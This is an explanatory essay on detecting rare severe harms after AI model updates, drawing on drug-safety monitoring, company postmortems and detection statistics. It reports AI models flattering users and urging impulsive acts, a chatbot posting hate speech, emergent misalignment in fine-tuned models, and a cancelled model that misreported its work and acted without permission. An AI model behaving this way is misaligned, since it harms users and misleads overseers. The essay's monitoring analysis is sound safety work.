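# Detecting rare severe harms after AI model updates

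## What changes when a model is updated, and which harms are at issue?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of data. A model update is any change to a deployed AI system that alters how it behaves, and one product may be updated every few weeks. Most updates improve the product or make no difference that users notice, but occasionally one introduces a fault. If the fault appears in one conversation in a hundred, testers will probably catch it, or users will complain within days. If it leads to a death after one conversation in several million, ordinary testing will probably miss it, and the death may never be reported to the company.

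Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that studies of a drug before approval seldom include more than 3,000 people. The rarest side effects therefore come to light only once ordinary patients take the drug, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. They collect reports of suspected harm, look for unusual patterns in them and take a drug off the market if the evidence of harm is serious enough. Several researchers want AI companies and governments to do something similar. How well these methods work for AI models depends partly on what an update changes and partly on the kind of harm that follows.

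### What an update can alter

The most obvious thing an update can change is the model's training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, builds an update. It starts with a base model that has already been through a long first round of training, and trains it further on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals represent different aims, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. These later stages are called post-training.

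OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. Such updates often combine many small changes that staff have tested separately, and the combination can behave differently from its parts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. The company's early diagnosis was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery together.

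An update need not involve training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, and a single line in it can affect a model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, told its programming assistant Claude Code to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader testing then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after release. In March it had also lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. Users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed that change after about a month.

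Problems can also arise, less visibly, in the serving software, which runs the model on the company's machines and feeds it the conversation so far. Anthropic meant to save time by clearing the model's old reasoning once from any session that had sat idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn. The model itself had not changed, but Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

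Routing determines which model or machine handles a request. A company that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger model can change the answers users get by changing which questions count as hard. Routing can also fail. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One of them sent requests to the wrong type of server, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

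Finally, an update can change the filters, which are separate programs that block a request or an answer. A filter may let through instructions for a weapon if it is too loose, or cut somebody off in the middle of a crisis if it is too strict.

### Why a small change can spread

Training a model on one subject changes the same internal numbers it uses for every other subject, so it can affect the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Researchers have seen this in experiments on what they call emergent misalignment. They fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further, using harmful examples from one narrow field. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the model then misbehaves in contexts unrelated to that field. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in a model trained on insecure computer code, according to *Emergent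 Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

The misbehaviour varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found broad but uneven misalignment across its test questions, so a short list of spot checks could miss a bad update.

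Researchers have not settled why the effect spreads so widely. One family of explanations is that narrow training strengthens a general character, or "persona", inside the model. In support of this, researchers have found similar patterns of internal activity in separately trained models, and have changed the models' behaviour by altering those patterns. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that this work relies too heavily on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals.

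These experiments train models on deliberately bad data, which a company would not knowingly use for a product. They therefore show that narrow training can have wide effects, but not how often routine updates have such effects. OpenAI concluded from its experience with GPT-4o that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch."

### Three kinds of rare severe harm

A rare severe harm is death, serious injury or damage of similar severity that follows a very small share of conversations or tasks. These harms arise in situations that have little in common, so a monitoring method that works for one may be useless for another.

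One harm at issue is injury to a single user over a long exchange, such as suicide or a deepening delusion. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) lists the case of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after conversations with an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. The lawsuit over the death alleges that the chatbot cultivated dependency and ignored signs of suicidal thinking. No single message in such a case has to look dangerous. Williams and Scurrell argue that because such harm builds up over months, checking individual answers before release cannot find it, even in principle.

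Harm of this kind could show as a raised rate. Suicide and psychosis happen without chatbots, and a bad update adds cases to the background rate, which is how often they would occur without the update. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 users a week die by suicide within a day of using a chatbot, for reasons unconnected with it, and that an update adds 20 more. Somebody with access to both numbers could see the change from 40 to 60. Exposure, the number of people or conversations an update reaches, is large enough for such counts to be informative. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report on the Virginia legislature's website, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and adds that many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support.

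An update could also contribute to a single event with many victims. It might weaken a model's refusals or add a skill, and one user among hundreds of millions might then get the help needed for a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Models already have some of the relevant skills. Williams and Scurrell note that by mid-2026 the leading models could find large numbers of zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) on their own. Until the first such disaster happens, there is no rate to monitor, and a system that relies on reports of completed harm would detect the problem only afterward. Only the precursors can recur, such as attempts, near misses, and answers that should have been refusals. OpenAI said in 2025 that it tests "potentially frontier" models for dangerous abilities like these before release, but it is unclear whether this covers routine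 updates that nobody classes as frontier.

The remaining kind of harm is a damaging action by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running commands, editing files or moving money. It falls somewhere between the other kinds. Lesser accidents, such as deleted files, could happen across many tasks and leave records, so a count could reveal an update that made them more common, but an agent might disable a hospital's systems only once. Agents also remove a safeguard, because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent acts on its own mistakes. Williams and Scurrell describe this as a transfer of authority from the user to the system, and they call extending their monitoring framework to agents their most urgent remaining technical challenge.

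### What drug regulators learned from thalidomide

The German company Chemie-Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative. It also relieved nausea, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) recounts what followed. The drug went on sale in 46 countries, advertised as completely safe, and caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, most visibly shortened or missing limbs. Reports of such births came in for some time before two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently linked them to the drug in 1961. Most of the world had withdrawn thalidomide by 1962, and the wave of malformations ended. The United States had never approved it, because Frances Kelsey, a physician at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doubted its safety and resisted pressure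 to approve it.

Thalidomide's harm took roughly four years to recognise, even though the injuries were conspicuous and the effect was large. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) gives McBride's figures of malformations in 1.5% of babies ordinarily and in up to 20% where the mother had taken thalidomide, a rise of up to thirteenfold. The injuries were also somewhat distinctive, since the various defects occur separately in other conditions but, Vargesson notes, rarely together. A suicide after a chatbot conversation has no comparable feature to link it to the chatbot.

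Testing would not easily have caught it either. Mice, the usual test animal, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or primates. The drug also harms an embryo only between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, so most people who took it were never at risk of this injury.

Doctors had written to medical journals about suspected drug harms since the nineteenth century, and governments made this reporting systematic after thalidomide. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for such reports, in 1964, and the World Health Organization started an international programme with ten member countries in 1968. This field is called pharmacovigilance, and its terms are worth borrowing exactly.

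An adverse event is a bad outcome that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse reaction is an adverse event caused by the product. Regulators rarely have proof of causation, so they apply the second term more loosely. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) requires only that a causal link be "at least a reasonable possibility".

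A signal is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not yet proof. The European Medicines Agency's definition also includes new aspects of a known link, such as a change in frequency, which would occur if an update made a familiar chatbot harm more common. A signal can easily be false. The agency's *Signal management* page explains that the patient's illness or another medicine may be the real cause of the harm.

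If a man who talks to a chatbot every night dies by suicide a week after an update, his death is an adverse event. It is an adverse reaction only if the chatbot's behaviour contributed to it, and his case alone may never show whether it did. A dozen similar deaths in the same fortnight, with similar passages in the transcripts, would be a signal. Public discussion often ignores these distinctions. *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on chatbots and mental health, objects to the label "AI-induced psychosis" because it implies a causal link that the evidence does not yet support.

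"Rare" also has a fixed meaning on European drug labels. According to Balendran and colleagues, it means between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients, and "very rare" means fewer than one in 10,000. By this standard, most of the harms at issue here are very rare. But in a product with 500 million users, a harm to one user in a million still affects 500 people.

### How far a model resembles a drug

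Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for monitoring algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, gave an early full comparison with drug safety, going through its practices one by one and asking what the AI equivalent would be. The term has since caught on within medicine; *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* calls it established.

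Others have applied the idea to general-purpose AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue for a government system of adverse event reports, and credit earlier proposals by Neel Guha, Jessica Dai and their respective colleagues. The American Medical Association has asked for safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for chatbots (MedCity News, 2026). More recently, Williams and Scurrell adapted pharmacovigilance into one tier of a scheme for outside evaluators. They include separate baselines for each age group, arguing that a jump in session length may be healthy in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents.

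The table sets a typical prescription drug beside a typical chatbot or agent that a company runs on its own servers.

| | Prescription drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of exposure | Months or years, as doctors take it up | Hours or days; OpenAI's April 2025 update took two days |
| How often the product changes | The formula usually stays the same for years | Every few weeks, counting prompts and software |
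| Does the maker see each use? | No | It can see the conversation, but not what happens to the user afterwards |
| Does a professional stand between product and user? | Usually a doctor and a pharmacist | Usually nobody |
| Can the maker recall it? | It can stop sales, but packets stay in people's homes | It can restore the earlier version, in about a day in OpenAI's case |

An AI company is much better placed than a drug maker to record how its product is used and to recall it. It loses both advantages when users download a model and run it themselves, because it sees none of that use and cannot take the copies back.

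On the other rows, harms are easier to detect for the drug. A regulator can pool years of reports about one unchanging compound, while reports about a model version may still be arriving after it has been replaced. An update can also reach every user before the first report comes in. The most serious disadvantage may be the lack of a professional who could notice the harm. A doctor knows the patient's history, can suspect that a drug is responsible, and knows where to report it. A user who is losing touch with reality is poorly placed to suspect the chatbot or report it, and a chatbot that agrees with everything will not prompt them to.

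Two people using the same version of a model may also have had quite different exposures, because what it produces depends on what the user types, whereas a tablet contains the same substance for everyone who takes it. In a related discussion of hospitals, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that existing methods for monitoring medical AI break down for general-purpose models. Those methods follow each model in its own task and are based on the assumption that it will get worse as its patients come to differ from those in the data it learned from. The paper proposes organising monitoring around abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising, reasoning or keeping to safety rules. An error too infrequent to stand out in any one task might then be visible when the tasks are monitored together.

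## How have harmful updates been discovered so far?

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published an account of an update that went wrong, with dates, causes and some figures. Each company was describing its own mistakes, so its account warrants some caution. Journalists later interviewed OpenAI employees, and their reporting differs from the company's account on an important point.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

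OpenAI began releasing its flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The full reversal came about five days after the release began.

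The model's fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Some of its replies were merely silly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". But in the longer account it published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health.

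One cause was probably a new reward signal, which OpenAI built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

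A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.7, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.74. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.74, and training starts to push the model towards flattery even though nobody decided to reward it. A small increase in the ratings' weight may have no visible effect until the weight passes one third, where the order of the answers flips in this example.

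OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations, which are test questions that staff run without involving users, generally looked good. The A/B test, which compared how some users responded to the new version with how others responded to the old one, also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

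These results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Flattery could also improve the test's other measures, which were side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help, although the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

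Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model at length, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this model felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

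If OpenAI's version is right, its staff failed to identify the fault before launch. If the employees are right, staff did identify it and the company launched anyway, so better detection would not have been enough. In both versions, the company put the favourable numbers ahead of its testers' impressions, and OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Companies can't reasonably cancel every update that somebody finds odd. But the numbers measured whether users liked the model, and the testers were complaining about how the model won users' approval, so the good results were not evidence against the complaint.

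OpenAI promised afterwards that behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled a model planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was less lazy than its predecessor but less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission. Testing before release can therefore catch a change for the worse, at least if the company tests for the right behaviour and that behaviour is common enough to show up.

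### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. It replies publicly when users of the social network X mention @grok in a post. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

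xAI published its explanation late that Friday. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some code that prepares posts for the bot. The language model stayed the same, but the update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the ones the bot was already using. Staff saw bad replies the next morning and began to investigate. At about 3:13 p.m. they switched the bot off on X, some 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after they had first noticed the problem.

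To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations: they removed or changed parts of the system and checked whether the fault went away. They blamed three of the added instructions. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to understand the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human". None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI concluded that together they led the bot to put engaging replies ahead of its other values and to match whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

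It is less clear what xAI's own monitoring contributed. According to the company's full statement, reproduced on the web page *groks instructies*, xAI normally tests each new language model by itself, then connects it to the bot and tests the whole system, including with people trying to provoke bad behaviour. Technical staff monitor the live bot and also use feedback from X users. The statement does not include test results for the faulty update or specify whether staff or users noticed the replies first. The replies were public, so anyone on X could read them and pass them on.

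Early explanations were unreliable. Grok's own explanation, at around 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, was "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact. xAI later said the language model was not the cause. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is closer to the final diagnosis but leaves out the code change. A few days before the incident, he had advertised an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's answers, so an outside observer could easily have suspected the wrong update.

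xAI did not have to settle any of this before acting. It could turn the bot off first and look for the faulty lines afterwards. It then deleted them, tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had set off the bad replies, and added further checks before release. The statement mentions no physical harm to anyone.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's three infrastructure faults took longer to find and were less visible from outside the company. Users could see that an answer was poor but not why, and most of the bad answers were in private conversations. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the dates.

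The routing error began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines, which sent far more requests to the wrong servers, reaching a peak of 16% two days later. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that if one message went to the wrong server, the next ones in that conversation probably did too, so some people had whole sessions go badly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished deploying the fix by 18 September.

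On 25 August a wrong setting on one type of server began to corrupt Claude's output. A language model writes by giving every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next and choosing among the likely ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and code contained obvious errors. Anthropic identified the problem and reversed the change on 2 September, after eight days. This was the quickest fix of the three, and the odd characters probably helped, since ordinary variation in quality does not produce them.

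The last fault also affected the choice of tokens, but left no such trace. Software on the servers used an approximate shortcut to find the most probable tokens. Different parts of the calculation stored numbers at different levels of precision, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a symptom of this problem. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden. Whether the bug appeared depended on what the machine had just been doing and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

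Anthropic reversed this change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there, so in at least that case the company acted before it had proof, as xAI did.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a model that makes more of them may still get full marks on a test task. The tests were also not sensitive enough to distinguish a working system from a slightly broken one. And the company was not running them continuously on the servers customers were using, where a routing error would have shown up.

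User reports were also hard to interpret. The faults had different symptoms and affected different models on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no good way to match online reports with its recent changes, and nobody immediately connected the rise with the traffic change made that day.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Relaxing these rules has a downside, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. Anthropic chose to keep the restrictions and build better tools for investigating the reports that users do send. In *Model output quality* (2025), its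 public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

The company also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who thought this was the wrong lesson. He was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Hearn has a point about the token-selection bug, since a program can check directly whether the most probable token is missing. Such checks seem less likely to help in a case like GPT-4o, where all the software worked as intended.

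### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic published a similar postmortem in April 2026 about its three changes to Claude Code: the lower reasoning effort (in place for 34 days), the erased reasoning (15 days) and the word limits (4 days). Users again noticed first. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

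The reasoning bug is the most instructive of these failures because Anthropic had many chances to catch it. It got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were often using different versions of Claude Code from customers. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

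Users had separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast, and Anthropic now believes that the same bug was responsible. Each time the software erased old reasoning, it could no longer reuse stored work from earlier in the session and had to reprocess more text. Tracking computing use might therefore have exposed the bug, which the quality tests missed.

Outsiders could investigate too, because Claude Code leaves records on the user's computer. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first to editing code straight away, and that it was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in the audit, but it describes similar symptoms. An ordinary ChatGPT user who thinks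 the chatbot has changed would struggle to collect comparable evidence.

The lower reasoning effort was a different sort of failure, because Anthropic's tests had shown slightly less intelligent results and the company accepted this in exchange for faster answers. It announced the change inside the product. When users complained, it tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Much of the 34-day delay came from the company's reluctance to change its mind, so more sensitive tests might not have shortened it.

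Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to more gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. It also later tested its AI code reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may catch more such software faults before release, though one successful test on a known bug is limited evidence.

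### A harmless habit that took months to explain

Developers do not always find the cause of a change soon after noticing it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model addressed them with odd familiarity. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include the words in their investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

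This did not seem alarming, and the habit grew. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality then offered by ChatGPT. That personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style had been scoring answers that mentioned creatures more highly, and the habit had then spread to answers without that personality.

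By the time OpenAI traced the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also picked up the habit of mentioning goblins. The company had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress it. This habit is about as easy to monitor as a behaviour can be, because a computer can count the word in every answer. Even so, OpenAI took several months and more than one generation of models to explain it, partly because nobody had a strong reason to hurry.

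### Comparing the cases

The table measures each fault from the start of its release until the company reversed it or switched the product off.

| Update | Who noticed first? | What did the company's tests show? | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some expert testers before launch, then users | Good offline results, and users in the A/B test liked it | About 5 days |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI saw bad replies the next morning; its statement leaves open whether users saw them first | xAI gave no results | 16 hours |
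| Claude routing error, 2025 | Users | No clear decline | 30 days |
| Claude corrupted output, 2025 | Users | No clear decline | 8 days |
| Claude token-selection bug, 2025 | Users | No clear decline | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, 2026 | Users | Slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, 2026 | Users | Tests and reviews missed the bug | 15 days |
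| Claude Code word limits, 2026 | Anthropic's staff, while investigating users' complaints | No decline at first, then a 3% drop in broader tests | 4 days |

AI companies took between 16 hours and about five weeks to reverse these updates. Doctors took about four years to recognise the harm from thalidomide, but the comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should. In their accounts of these faults, the companies mention no deaths or injuries. Users reported changes they could see in the answers, and the faults were common enough for many people to make the same complaint at once.

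Even a fairly common fault could go unrecognised for weeks. Claude's routing error affected about one Sonnet 4 request in 125 from 5 August, but complaints rose sharply only on 29 August, when a second change made the error much more frequent. A harm that followed one request in a million would be 8,000 times rarer than the original error. Some misrouted requests may still have produced good answers, so visible failures were probably rarer than one in 125, but probably still far more common than one in a million.

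The sample is also biased, because the table can include only faults that somebody found. If an update in 2025 caused a few dozen deaths among hundreds of millions of users and nobody connected them with it, there would be no postmortem or detection time to include. We therefore can't use the table to rule out that rare severe harms typically take months or years to detect, or that companies never discover most of them.

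Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, before the April update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users. The users wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

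The reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The article does not attribute these cases to particular updates, and Raine began talking about suicide before the April update. But it shows that journalists and a bereaved family uncovered harms that OpenAI had no system for finding.

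OpenAI's rollback also left the underlying problem in place. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and the company did not want to lose those gains. Its flattery was less conspicuous than the April update's and did not provoke the same backlash. OpenAI withdrew the April update within five days but did not release GPT-5, a less validating default model, until August.

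## How rare a harm can be found before an update reaches everyone?

Testing before release works well when a fault is common. It was enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

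A fault that appears once in a million conversations is much harder to find, and simple arithmetic gives the number of test conversations needed.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a company runs n test conversations and finds no harmful answer. If each conversation independently has a probability p of producing one, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants to know the largest p that is still plausible. By convention, that is the p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

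(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If there are no cases in n trials, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for reading reports of operations with no complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30. Aronson points out in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that a side effect nobody has in a trial of 1,000 people could still affect up to 0.3% of patients. Even larger trials can leave doubt, as the trials of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield did about a rare bowel obstruction.

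If a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 10,000 test conversations, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, a product with 500 million conversations a week could still give 150,000 harmful answers in that time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million conversations without a harmful answer. A company can run that many if one AI model plays the user and another grades the answers, but the grader has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in three million conversations, and somebody has to check every flagged answer to find the few real cases.

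The upper bound is also easy to misuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds chosen to be conservative may backfire when people use them in further calculations. After 100 conversations with no harm, the bound is 3% for every possible harm, however implausible. A company that treated this bound as the actual risk would rate a trivial change after a short clean test as more dangerous than a major change after a long clean test. The paper recommends using all the available information, which for an AI update would include the record of earlier versions.

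Because no one is actually harmed in a test, the company counts harmful answers, which are presumably more common than the deaths or injuries that follow them and so easier to find. If one death followed every 500 answers that encourage a suicidal user, a death rate of one per million conversations would mean one such answer per 2,000 conversations. A test of 6,000 conversations would then have a 95% chance of including at least one. But nobody knows the real ratio, and harm that builds up over months may not involve any single answer that a tester would count as harmful.

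### Comparing the new version with the old

Many harms also happen without the update, so the company has to show that the new version produces more of them than the old one did, not just that a case occurred.

If the harm occurs at a rate of p₀ per conversation with the old version and p₁ with the new one, and the company observes n conversations with each, it should expect np₀ cases with the old version and np₁ with the new, a difference of n(p₁ − p₀). Counts of rare, independent events have a variance roughly equal to their average, so the standard deviation of the difference is about √(n(p₀ + p₁)).

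The company wants to avoid false alarms, so it reacts only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce 5% of the time, counting both directions. It also wants an 80% chance of noticing a real increase. For that, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold:

n(p₁ − p₀) = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(n(p₀ + p₁))

Solving for n gives the number of conversations needed in each group:

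n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²

If an update doubles a harm from one to two per million conversations, each group needs n = 7.84 × 0.000003 / 0.000001², or about 23.5 million conversations. Suppose the product handles 100 million conversations a day and the company gives the update to 1% of users first. That group has about a million conversations a day, so the comparison takes about 24 days. By then there should be about 24 cases in the group using the old version and 47 in the group using the new one.

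The difference, about 24 excess cases, does not depend on how rare the harm is. The expected number of excess cases is n(p₁ − p₀), which equals 7.84 × (p₁ + p₀)/(p₁ − p₀). If the update doubles the rate of harm, the fraction is 3 whatever the old rate was. A rarer harm takes longer to detect, and at one per billion the same 1% rollout would take 64 years. But about as many people would suffer the harm before it was detected.

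Smaller increases are much harder to detect, as the table shows for a harm that starts at one per million.

| Increase in the harm | Excess cases before detection | Conversations per group | Time at a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 165 | 1.6 billion | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 39 | 78 million | 78 days |
| Doubling | 24 | 23.5 million | 24 days |
| Tripling | 16 | 7.8 million | 8 days |
| Tenfold | 10 | 1.1 million | 1 day |

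The formula is rough for the small counts in the last row. It also assumes groups of equal size, and a company can do better by comparing the 1% with everybody still on the old version. It then knows the old rate quite precisely, so detecting a doubling takes about 12 excess cases instead of 24. But a company that monitors 20 harms at the 5% level should expect one false alarm per update. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, it would need a threshold of about 3 standard deviations for each harm, which raises the number of excess cases needed with equal groups from 24 to about 45.

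All these numbers assume the company learns of every case. If it learns of only one in ten, about 240 excess cases will happen before it has learned of 24.

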